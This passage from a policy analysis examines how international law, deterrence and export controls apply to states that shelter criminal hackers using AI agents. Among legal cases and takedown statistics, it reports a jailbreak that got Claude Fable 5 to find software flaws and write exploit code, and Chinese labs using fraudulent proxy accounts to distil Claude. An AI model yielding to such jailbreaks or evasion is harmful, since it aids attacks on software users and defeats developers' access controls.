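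In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a looser test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. It held that "overall control" was enough for an organised military group. A state has overall control if it pays or equips the group and also helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military activity, even if it does not order each act. The tribunal still looked for specific instructions or later public approval for individuals and loose groups. The International Court of Justice kept the stricter "effective control" test in 2007, in a case between Bosnia and Serbia.

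Chatham House, a London research institute, says overall control is generally sufficient under the law of armed conflict. It considers a ransomware gang such as LockBit unlikely to meet the strict tests of Article 8. Suggesting targets, giving money or knowingly ignoring a gang's crimes is not enough by itself.

Under Article 11, a state also becomes responsible for conduct that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own. In the classic example, the 1979 seizure of the American embassy in Tehran, the International Court of Justice held that the occupation became Iran's act once Iranian leaders had approved it and decided to continue it. Praise alone is not enough. Chatham House doubts that Vladimir Putin's 2017 remarks that patriotic hackers might have interfered in American elections would meet the test.

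Some lawyers want a lower threshold for attributing hacking to states. Chatham House says the current tests date from when proxies mostly needed states to supply their weapons, whereas hackers can now buy what they need. A restricted AI model could partly restore that dependence, because a gang might be unable to get one without a state. But dependence would not satisfy the effective control test, since the contras relied heavily on American support and Nicaragua still lost on this point.

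### The duty not to look away

Governments have tried to deal with proxies more directly. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on 11 norms for behaviour in cyberspace. Under one of them, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts that involve computers. The group also wrote in its report that states must not use proxies to commit such acts, and should seek to ensure that non-state actors do not commit them from their territory. The norms are not binding, and their wording fits crime poorly because, strictly speaking, only a state, or someone whose conduct counts as a state's, can commit an internationally wrongful act.

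The norm on territory draws on an older legal idea, due diligence. In 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible in 1949 without deciding who had laid the mines, because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. For hacking, due diligence would require a state that knows of harmful activity on its territory to take reasonable steps against it, but not necessarily to succeed.

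According to Chatham House, most states that have published a position say that due diligence binds states in cyberspace, as do the European Union and the African Union. The United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand dispute that it is part of customary international law, the unwritten law that binds all states. The United States and Britain therefore reject the legal duty that would most naturally apply to Russia's safe haven, even though they are among its most persistent critics.

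The states that accept the duty have not agreed on what it requires. It is unclear whether the duty applies only when a government knows about the activity or also when it should have known. These states also disagree about whether a government must prevent attacks or only act against those it learns about.

### One hospital, four relationships

Suppose a gang in Country A uses AI agents to attack a hospital in Country B in peacetime. Within three hours the agents lock the patient records, and the hospital has to send ambulances elsewhere. Investigators identify the gang, but the responsibility Country B can attribute to Country A depends on the gang's relationship with the state.

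| Relationship | Is Country A responsible for the attack? | Could Country A have broken another rule? | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered: officials told the gang to attack | Yes, if the attack broke international law | Not needed | The instruction |
| Equipped: officials supplied the model | Not for that reason alone | Possibly, by supplying it | The transfer and its purpose |
| Tolerated: officials knew and did nothing | No | Yes, if due diligence is binding | Warnings that officials ignored |
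| Unknown: nobody can show a link | Not on this evidence | None that Country B can prove | Whatever could reveal a link |

If an officer ordered the attack, the use of AI agents to do the hacking makes no difference under Article 8. Attribution is harder if the officer asked the gang only to steal files from the health ministry, and the agents locked a hospital's computers in carrying out that request. Under the International Law Commission's commentary on Article 8, the test is whether unauthorised conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. That test would be difficult to apply to agents that choose their own methods, as the Hugging Face case suggests.

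Country B would also have to show that the attack broke a rule, such as the ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs. Chatham House says no state has yet explicitly linked a public accusation of hacking to a violation of international law.

Supplying a model would not by itself make Country A responsible for the attack. In the Nicaragua case, the United States gave the contras much more than one tool, and the court still did not treat their abuses as acts of the United States. Even the looser Tadić test requires a role in organising, coordinating or planning, as well as support. But Country A might be responsible for supplying the model, because the court did find that the United States had broken international law by arming and training the contras.

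The comparison works less well for criminals. The contras were trying to force political change on Nicaragua, whereas a gang may only want a ransom. If Country A hoped the attacks would put pressure on Country B's government, Country B could argue that supplying the gang was a form of intervention. If officials simply sold the gang access for money, which rule they broke is much less clear. Article 16 covers helping another state commit a wrongful act, not helping a gang.

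Attribution could also depend on how the state shares the model. A state that hands over weights has little control over what happens next. If it hosts the model instead, the attack runs partly on its own processors, and its officials could watch and stop it. That is closer to effective control, but the power to intervene may not be enough without evidence that officials used it to direct the operation. No international court has decided a case about a hosted model, and until one does, a state that wants to avoid responsibility may have a reason not to look at its own logs.

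If Country A only tolerated the gang, the attack is not legally attributable to it. Country B's best argument is that Country A failed in its duty of due diligence, and that argument would be stronger if Country B had already sent Country A the gang members' names and addresses and received no help. The speed of AI makes this duty harder to apply. An attack that takes three hours may be over before any official hears of it, so a duty to stop only attacks in progress would achieve very little. A duty to act against the gang before its next attack would be more useful, but states have not agreed that due diligence extends to prevention.

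When the relationship is unknown, Country B must rely on inference. The Corfu Channel judgment allows this, because a victim can rarely collect direct proof inside another state's territory. But the inference must leave no room for reasonable doubt, and the court said that control of territory does not by itself prove knowledge.

Country B might once have argued that no gang could have carried out such an attack without a state's help. That argument now fails if the gang could have downloaded or rented access to a suitable model. To make the argument now, Country B would have to show that no model available to the gang on the day of the attack could have done the job. It would also have to rule out a theft from an AI company before it could accuse Country A of supplying the model.

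## Can states be deterred from arming criminals with AI?

Deterring a government means convincing it that an action will do it more harm than good. Western governments have tried for years to deter Russia from using criminal hackers, but in March 2026 Chatham House found no public evidence that takedowns, indictments or sanctions had changed Moscow's reliance on these hackers. Police operations that make the criminals' work harder have achieved more, although the effects often fade within weeks.

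### Punishment, denial and norms

A government deters by punishment when it threatens to answer an attack with penalties such as sanctions. It deters by denial when it makes the attack likely to fail, for example by fixing flaws or seizing the attackers' servers. A norm, or shared rule about acceptable behaviour, deters a state that would lose standing or partners by breaking it. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), political scientist Joseph Nye adds entanglement, where a state holds back because an attack would also hurt its own economy.

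Denial depends least on knowing who was behind an attack. A hospital that fixes a security flaw is safer from a gang whether or not an intelligence service helped the gang. Punishment depends on it most, because a government has to identify the sponsor, persuade allies to join in, and make the sponsor expect this in advance. A norm works only if other countries believe the accusation, but the accusation can be modest, for example that a government ignored repeated warnings about a gang.

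Punishment is a much less effective deterrent when the sponsor's identity is in doubt. In the invented example of a state that gives a gang revocable access to its model, the state had a net gain of 29 units before counting the consequences of exposure. To deter it, other countries must threaten a punishment of more than 116 units if the chance of exposure is 25 per cent, and more than 580 units if the chance is 5 per cent.

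False accusations weaken the threat further. Suppose the state expects a 15 per cent chance of punishment even if it gives the gang nothing, because everyone suspects it anyway. Holding back then lowers its risk only from 25 to 15 per cent, so the punishment has to exceed 290 units to deter it. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020), by Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, finds a related effect in a formal model. When one potential attacker becomes more aggressive, the others do too, because the victim is more likely to blame the first one for their attacks.

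Threats against the criminals also fail, because police often know who the hackers are but cannot arrest them. According to SWP, German police have arrested close to 70 per cent of the suspects they have put on their most wanted list since 1999. The list also includes 26 people with suspected links to the Russian criminal underground, who are not expected to be caught.

### Arrests abroad

Roman Seleznev's arrest in the Maldives showed that the FSB's protection ended at the Russian border. However, the arrest came five years after the failed attempt in Moscow, and a prisoner exchange later freed him with most of his sentence unserved. Another hacker could reasonably conclude that he is safest staying in Russia, and that the Russian government may bargain for his release if he is arrested abroad.

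Prosecutors usually keep charges secret so that suspects will travel without fear of arrest. In May 2025 the United States published charges it had filed against 17 people in 2022, which had led to no arrests. SWP sees the publication as a sign of how unlikely arrests had become.

Some suspects still live in or travel to countries where they can be arrested. Chatham House mentions Russians connected with the Phobos ransomware whom South Korea and Italy arrested and extradited. It also describes Victoria Dubranova, a Ukrainian who was extradited to face trial in the United States, which charged her in 2025 with helping two pro-Russian hacking groups. Prosecutors say Russian military intelligence founded and funded one of the groups, which damaged the controls of public water systems in several American states.

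Such cases probably worry people at the edge of a network more than its leaders. When European police warned volunteers in one of the groups that they could face prosecution, the authorities believed some less committed members dropped out, but nobody has verified how many. An officer who supplies an AI model from Moscow has much less to fear than those volunteers.

### Sanctions

Chatham House notes that people under sanctions often have few assets in the West, and that Russia has been willing to accept the damage to its reputation. EU governments also find it hard to agree on whom to sanction. Chatham House concludes that sanctions may be useful mainly for signalling and coordination rather than for changing behaviour immediately.

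Sanctions can still hurt a gang by discouraging its victims from paying. After the United States sanctioned Evil Corp in December 2019, American companies risked breaking the law if they paid it a ransom. The gang responded by renaming its ransomware, and its members later used other gangs' software, including LockBit. The sanctions made the gang's work harder but did not stop it. This pressure would be weaker on a gang that uses AI to steal cryptocurrency directly, because it doesn't need its victims to agree to pay.

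### How quickly do gangs recover?

The best available comparison is *What To Do Against Ransomware?* by Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, which examines what happened after 29 interventions, mostly by police. It covers February 2020 to March 2024 and uses data on 12,250 victims that 134 gangs named on their leak pages, the websites where gangs publish stolen data when a victim refuses to pay.

Twelve of the 29 interventions came too late, because the gang had already stopped or changed its name. Sanctions were especially slow, with four out of five coming after that point. In the other 17 cases, the gang continued eight times, stopped seven times and took a new name twice. Takedowns of leak pages seem to have worked best. Gangs stopped after five of the eight interventions that included one, but after only two of the other nine.

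These results are encouraging but weak. Ransomware names do not last long (Meurs and colleagues cite an average of 70 days in 2022), so some of the seven gangs might have stopped without police action. According to the study's summary, gangs that continued had fewer victims afterwards, but the difference was not statistically significant. One of them, Cl0p, listed 66 victims before Ukrainian police arrested six people in 2021, and listed 464 after the arrests. Leak pages also leave out most victims who pay.

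The takedown of the ransomware gang LockBit is the most important success. Britain's National Crime Agency, in *Operation Cronos*, blamed the gang for a quarter of ransomware attacks in the year before the takedown. In February 2024, police from more than ten countries seized its sites and exposed its internal data. LockBit soon had a new site, but Chatham House says that the criminals who had rented its software lost trust in it and that its activity fell sharply. But other things were changing at the same time. Crooke (2025), in *Crackdowns and takedowns*, connects slower growth in ransomware with the break-up of large gangs and victims' declining willingness to pay.

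Services that sell simpler attacks recover faster. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied websites that flood a target with traffic for a few dollars. In December 2022 the FBI seized the web addresses of the 48 largest, about half of those then operating. More than half returned, typically within a day, but with 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors. Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 per cent, for six weeks at most. A second round of seizures in May 2023 had almost no effect on the number of attacks, although some operators left the business.

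*Marked for Disruption* (2021) cites an earlier study of takedowns of botnets (networks of hijacked computers), which also found that most takedowns had little effect after six weeks. The effects lasted longer when takedowns included seizures.

### Operation Endgame

Since May 2024, police in Europe and North America have applied these lessons in Operation Endgame, a continuing campaign against the malware that gives ransomware gangs their first access to a network. Fortune (2024) reported four arrests in the first phase. A year later, police were pursuing successor groups, according to SecuringIndustry's *Operation ENDGAME cracks down on ransomware*. Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors, published the figures for November 2025, and its *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) covers June 2026.

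| Phase | Servers | Domains | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | over 100 | over 2,000 | 4 arrests |
| May 2025 | 300 | 650 | 20 arrest warrants |
| November 2025 | 1,025 | 20 | Main suspect arrested in Greece |
| June 2026 | 326 | 142 | €41 million in cryptocurrency frozen |
| November 2026 | 235 | 257 | No arrests or charges |

The numbers measure what police seized, not how much crime they prevented. In June 2026, for example, police dismantled the network of StealC, a program that steals passwords. By October its seller was back with a new tool that gives an attacker remote control of a computer and reuses StealC's code byte for byte, according to Varonis' *StealC Is Back, and This Time It's a RAT*. The old network returned too. Martin (2026), in *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year*, reports that police found it through a hosting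 company that the FBI had seized in October. Otto (2026), in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*, reports that police seized 102 servers the second time.

Carsten Meywirth, head of cybercrime at Germany's federal police, argues that criminals leave new leads when they rebuild. This makes repeated small operations worthwhile even when the effect of each one wears off. Meurs and colleagues also recommend frequent small interventions over a single large one. But AI could make the effects wear off sooner. If agents can rent servers and rebuild a network overnight, police will have to act much faster to keep a gang offline.

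*Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, by Smeets, MacColl and colleagues, proposes judging an operation against ransomware by its severity, its scope, how long the damage lasts, and what it signals to others. By those measures, a seizure could badly disrupt one gang but send no new signal to the gang's state sponsor.

### Hacking the hackers

Western police also hack criminals' systems. RUSI's *Western Law Enforcement Agencies are Going on the Cyber Offensive* describes American, British and Australian police taking over criminals' technology and removing malware from victims' machines, often without the owners' knowledge. Intelligence services can be targets too. In October 2024, Microsoft and the US Department of Justice seized 107 domains that a hacking group run by the FSB's Centre 18, and criminals working for that group, had used.

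This approach would work less well against a state that hosts an AI model for a gang. Police with a court order can seize a rented server in Amsterdam, but they can't seize a foreign government's data centre. Hacking it would be an operation against a state, which might retaliate. Governments could more safely target the rented servers, hijacked devices and payment services that connect the gang to its victims.

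### The American talks with Russia

The clearest test of diplomatic pressure began in May 2021, when the DarkSide gang attacked Colonial Pipeline, which supplies almost half the fuel used on the American East Coast. In June President Joe Biden met Vladimir Putin in Geneva and gave him a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that should be off limits. In July the REvil gang hit up to 1,500 businesses through software made by Kaseya. Biden then told Putin that he expected Russia to act against gangs on its soil, even those the state had not sponsored, if the United States supplied enough information.

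American and Russian officials held talks over the following months. On 14 January 2022, the FSB announced that it had raided 14 suspected members of REvil at the request of the United States. Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later, and in April it said that the United States had closed the channel for these talks. In October 2024, a court in St Petersburg sentenced four of the men to between four and a half and six years in prison, mainly for dealing in stolen payment data.

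REvil had already stopped operating by the time of the arrests. Meurs and colleagues found that it listed its last victim on 16 October 2021, after American agencies had reportedly hacked its servers. Russia therefore gave up a gang that was no longer of much use, at a time when it wanted concessions over Ukraine. But the raids showed that the FSB could find and arrest such people when it chose to, which makes it harder for Moscow to claim that it cannot act against other gangs.

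### Responses that need no proof of direction

SWP argues that because EU sanctions still depend on attribution, Europe needs responses that do not. It suggests disrupting criminal tools and restricting attackers' access to legitimate platforms. It also wants governments to share information regularly with friendly countries, which could then shut down hijacked or rented equipment on their own territory.

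These actions are faster because police who find a server attacking hospitals can ask its host to disconnect it without first deciding whether a state ordered the attack. They need technical evidence that they have the right server, but they don't have to persuade 27 governments to blame Russia. These actions also reduce what a state gains from a proxy, whatever their relationship.

These responses do not penalize the sponsoring state, though. If a gang loses its servers, the state can let it rent more, so the responses limit the harm from a proxy relationship without giving the state a strong reason to end it.

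### Should tolerance be enough?

A more demanding proposal is to hold a state accountable for sheltering a gang, even without proof that it gave orders. Chatham House considers this more promising than trying to loosen the legal tests for attributing a gang's actions to a state. Loosening them would take years, and the states that benefit from the current tests would oppose it. The claim against the state would rest on the disputed duty of due diligence.

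France and Switzerland say a victim state may respond to a breach of this duty with countermeasures, which are normally illegal acts that become lawful as a proportionate response to another state's wrongdoing. The victim could freeze the other state's assets or disable the servers involved, but it could not use force. Several European states and Japan also accept a plea of necessity in cyberspace, which requires no attribution. But it applies only to a grave and imminent danger that a state has no other way to avert, and the response must not seriously harm another state's essential interests.

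Chatham House also suggests learning from the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that assesses how well countries fight money laundering and publishes lists of those with serious weaknesses. Banks treat business with listed countries more cautiously. A similar list for cybercrime would judge a country's general record rather than one attack, so a single doubtful case would matter less. Politics would still affect such a list. The task force suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has not blacklisted it, despite repeated requests from Ukraine.

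The main objection to punishing states for tolerating criminals is that it risks mistakes and escalation. Attackers rent servers around the world, including in the United States, and no government knows about every criminal on its territory. The Hugging Face intrusion shows how easily a victim could blame the wrong party, since the attack came from an American company's own test and nobody had ordered it. A government that retaliated within hours might punish an uninvolved state, which might then retaliate.

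Supporters can answer that due diligence requires only a reasonable effort. A victim can first send the evidence, ask for action and wait, as Biden proposed to Putin. This gives an innocent government a chance to help, and a refusal is itself evidence. The argument is convincing for a gang that attacks for months from known addresses, but less so when AI agents finish an attack in three hours or when sharing the evidence would reveal an intelligence source. In those cases a victim can safely rely on denial but should be slow to punish.

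### Deterrence proposals for AI

The best-known proposal for deterrence in AI comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a situation called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that tries to gain overwhelming power through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might start with spying and covert cyber-attacks and could eventually bomb data centres.

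This threat does not fit criminal proxies well. It depends on rivals noticing a large project that needs data centres and staff, but a login that an officer gives to a gang is almost invisible. The threat is also far too severe for the offence, and hardly anyone would believe that a country would bomb a data centre because a ransomware gang had used it.

The strategy's second part, nonproliferation, is more relevant. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to track advanced AI chips, protect model weights from theft and build safeguards into models, much as governments restrict the materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They argue that rival powers share an interest in keeping catastrophic capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

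Rival states have agreed before to limit the spread of dangerous weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union both backed the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. In April 2004, two months after Abdul Qadeer Khan's confession, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which forbids states to help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and requires them to pass laws against it. No comparable rule covers AI models, and copies of a model are harder for inspectors to count than centrifuges.

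### Do rivals share an interest?

The risk of attacks at home probably deters states from giving criminals the weights of their strongest models, but deters them much less from giving other kinds of help. The safe-haven bargain requires a gang to spare its home country, but a gang that passes on a copied model cannot make later owners do the same. China and Russia already have victims of AI-assisted hacking, including the Changsha group's targets and the Russian companies counted by F6.

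A login or a single exploit is less risky to share, and a government that gains from attacks on its rivals has little reason to give up this option. The shared interest is also weaker for a state such as North Korea, which has no strong model of its own to lose.

The United States and China, which have the most valuable models to lose, are therefore the most likely to agree. In September 2026, after a summit, the American government announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. When the two presidents met again in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Neither government has publicly committed to keeping models from criminals.

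Even so, an incident channel could help prevent false blame. If AI agents attacked a Chinese hospital from American servers, Beijing could ask Washington about them before retaliating, and Washington could have the servers disconnected. The channel's usefulness depends largely on honest answers. The United States and Russia set up a similar link for cyber incidents in 2013, but when Barack Obama's administration used it in 2016 to warn Moscow about interference in the American election, Russia denied interfering. The new channel also leaves out Russia, the country with the best-documented safe haven for criminals.

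### What Western governments buy and license

Western governments buy from the same market for hacking tools that they want to control. In 2012 the US National Security Agency bought a subscription to exploits from the French company Vupen, whose founder later started the exploit broker Zerodium. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside company to unlock the iPhone of a gunman from the San Bernardino attack in California. The Washington Post later identified the company as Azimuth Security. L3Harris bought Azimuth in 2018 and made it part of Trenchant, from which Peter Williams stole exploits.

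These purchases differ from sheltering a ransomware gang, because Trenchant is a legal business and American prosecutors put Williams in prison. But government money rewards researchers for keeping flaws secret and helps create the tools that later leak.

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to limit irresponsible trade in commercial hacking tools. In April 2025 more than 20 states supported a voluntary code of practice that asks governments to oversee their own use of these tools and to consider a supplier's conduct before buying. In March 2026 Chatham House said that such schemes were adopted and enforced unevenly. A UN working group is drafting a binding convention on private military and security companies that would cover those working in cyberspace, but Chatham House thinks it is still some way off.

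Some American politicians want to let private hackers attack criminals abroad. A bill that Congressman David Schweikert introduced in August 2025 would allow the president to issue letters of marque, the licences that privateers once carried, against people involved in foreign cybercrime. Licence holders would have to post a bond, which they could lose if they broke the terms. The House sent the bill to committee, and it will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends in January 2027. An earlier proposal to let companies hack back at their attackers failed in both 2017 and 2019.

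Supporters can point out that police are short-staffed and that outsiders sometimes succeed. In 2023 the Ukrainian Cyber Alliance, an activist group, took down the leak page of the Trigona gang, which had listed 35 victims before the attack and 13 afterwards. The government that issued the licence would also be unable to deny its involvement, as with a privateer's licence.

A licensed hacker working for a reward may be less careful than a police officer. Criminals often attack through other victims' computers, so a private hacker with AI agents could easily disable a hospital's server while pursuing the gang that had hijacked it. Other governments could also copy the idea. If Russia licensed its own gangs to pursue people it called criminals in Ukraine, the United States would find it harder to object to the licences themselves and would have to dispute each target.

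Russian officers were protecting Seleznev long before any of these American bills, so Western behaviour does not explain the safe haven. But countries that have not taken sides are less likely to help enforce a rule against proxies if the governments promoting it are licensing their own. Those countries' cooperation determines where a suspect can travel and whether a rented server stays online.

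## What can export controls reach?

Export controls are laws about which goods, software and technical knowledge people may send abroad, and to whom, and they are meant to limit what a state or a gang can get. They work on people who fear the exporting country's courts, such as chip makers and cloud companies. No foreign court can stop an intelligence officer from giving a gang in the same city a login to the intelligence service's own model. Controls can affect that transfer only indirectly, by leaving the officer with a worse model to share.

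### How a control works

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most export controls on civilian technology with military uses. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's auditor, describes how the department keeps a list of controlled items, can require a licence to export them, and investigates people who export without one.

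An American distributor that wants to sell Nvidia H200 processors to a company in Shenzhen has to check whether the processor is on the control list, who the buyer is and what the buyer will do with it. Most sales to companies on BIS's blacklist, the Entity List, need a licence. Some uses, such as military intelligence, can require a licence even for unlisted items. Anyone who deliberately sells without a required licence risks up to 20 years in prison. The rules also cover resale, so a Malaysian company that buys the processors legally may need American permission to resell them to China.

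Intermediaries defeat this system because a seller usually knows the next buyer but not the final one. A front company takes a few days to set up, while investigators may need months to find out who owns it. Prosecutors then have to prove that the seller knew where the goods were going, and each extra company in the chain makes it easier for those before it to claim they didn't know.

In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close one gap by extending the blacklist's restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed firm. It suspended the change that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. According to figures that S&P Global (2026) cited in July, BIS had also added nobody to the blacklist since October 2025, the longest pause since 2008.

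### Smuggled chips

In October 2025 Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling Nvidia's H100 and H200 processors. Over about seven months, Hsu and others exported or tried to export processors worth at least $160 million, or about 5,000 of them at roughly $30,000 each. They falsified the shipping papers. The company received more than $50 million from China. Prosecutors alleged that others in the same investigation had used straw buyers, who told suppliers the processors were for customers in the United States, Taiwan or Thailand. Workers at American warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, Sandkyan.

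A month later, prosecutors in Florida charged four people over shipments made using Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that had never sold any property. According to the indictment, the group sent 400 of Nvidia's older A100 processors to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Investigators stopped two more shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s.

Prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese government of ordering or paying for either scheme. The smugglers seem to have been traders who saw a large profit, and a state could benefit from them without any contact. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that members of Congress are examining whether officials mishandled another investigation into chip diversion, in Singapore. That inquiry does not establish that anyone smuggled chips.

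A gang needs far fewer processors than a state does. Training a frontier model can take tens of thousands, so even Hsu's shipments might have covered only part of what a state would want. But the blocked Florida shipment contained 50 H200s, more than the 32 or so that could hold 1,000 working agents in the earlier example. If customs officers stopped most smuggled chips, they could seriously delay a national AI programme, but a gang could still get all the processors it needed.

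The rules also change with politics. On 8 December 2025, the day prosecutors announced the Hao Global case, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China.

### Rented computing

A Chinese company can use a processor it doesn't own by renting time on a machine in another country. Export law was hard to apply to this arrangement because the processor never enters China.

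The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November, restricts remote access to processors by controlling their shipment to data centres. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will supply large amounts of computing to companies based in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the aim as preventing companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

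The rule also requires licences for advanced processors going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Data centres, chip factories and exporters must find out who owns their customers.

The rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 chip scores about 15,800, so it takes roughly 760 of them to reach the threshold. The 10,000 agents in the earlier example needed about 256, or a third of that. The rule adds up the performance of linked data centres that share work, but a customer could apparently stay under the limit by renting from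 several unconnected companies.

A high threshold makes sense for BIS's stated aim of stopping Chinese companies from training advanced models. But it would not affect a gang running a stolen model, or even an intelligence service running one for several gangs.

BIS also says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule, and may respond with import restrictions or tighter controls on chips. This resembles the proposal to hold states accountable for sheltering hackers, but it is easier to do with chips. These countries want to buy them, and the United States can refuse to sell without first proving that a government broke a legal duty.

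### Model weights

The United States briefly had an export control specifically for model weights. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export the weights of certain closed models trained with at least 10^26 calculations.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* describes large exemptions. The control did not cover open-weight models or closed models weaker than the best open-weight one. Companies based in the United States and some allied countries could send weights abroad without applying for a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo.

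The control never had practical effect. In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, the head of BIS told enforcement officials to ignore the rule, as Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* explains. A year later, GAO found that the rule was still legally in effect because BIS had not finished repealing it. The November 2026 rule repealed it and, according to Morrison Foerster, removed the entry for model weights from the control list.

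As of December 2026, no entry on the US export control list specifically covers model weights. BIS can still restrict exports to particular users or for particular uses, and it can write to an individual company to require a licence.

The loss of the licence requirement probably matters little for criminal proxies, because neither a spy who steals weights nor an employee who sells them would apply for a licence. The more useful part of the rule was its security conditions for storing the most advanced American weights abroad, which might have made theft from a foreign data centre harder, whoever the thief was working for.

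### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its power over individual companies to restrict two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released them on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to approved partners. On 12 June, Anthropic received an order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that barred any foreign national from using either model without a licence.

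The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

There are two accounts of the government's reason. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter, which cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter gave no details, and said the company understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards.

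The two accounts are compatible, since a jailbreak would make Fable 5 more useful to foreign spies. Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then found that every model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, a foreign service could have got everything the jailbreak offered from other models. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks.

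Some suspicion about the administration's motives is reasonable, because it was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. But I have seen no evidence that the dispute caused the order.

The legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The order took the form of an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence. Four members of Congress from both parties wrote in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) that they understood the letter to rely on a regulation about military intelligence users. They asked the department to confirm this and to explain whether it had skipped a required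 public process. Kessler later said that such letters do not need approval from the other departments that review licence applications.

Lawyers questioned whether the law allows the order. Export control experts told Reuters that developers mostly provide models by remote access, which the regulations do not cover. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) said the order stretches laws on transferring technology to cover merely using a model.

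The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June, after reviewing what it called "diversion risks", it let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases.

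The episode shows that a government can cut off a hosted model within hours. But the order also cut off people who were using the models to fix software, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift it. The order ended foreigners' authorized access to Mythos 5, but it would not have stopped a spy who had already stolen a copy from using it.

### How Chinese labs reached Claude

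Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but Chinese AI companies have used it on a huge scale, mostly to distil its abilities into their own models. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused foreign groups of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" for such distillation, as ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* reports. OpenAI and Anthropic made similar complaints earlier that year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

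In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA jointly warned about campaigns to distill US AI models. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that the agencies thought Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it.

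Anthropic published counts for five labs. Xiaomi is not among the companies the agencies named, and Zhipu is the Chinese name of Z.ai.

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May–July | over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May–July | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | no figure |
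| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | over 1,500 |

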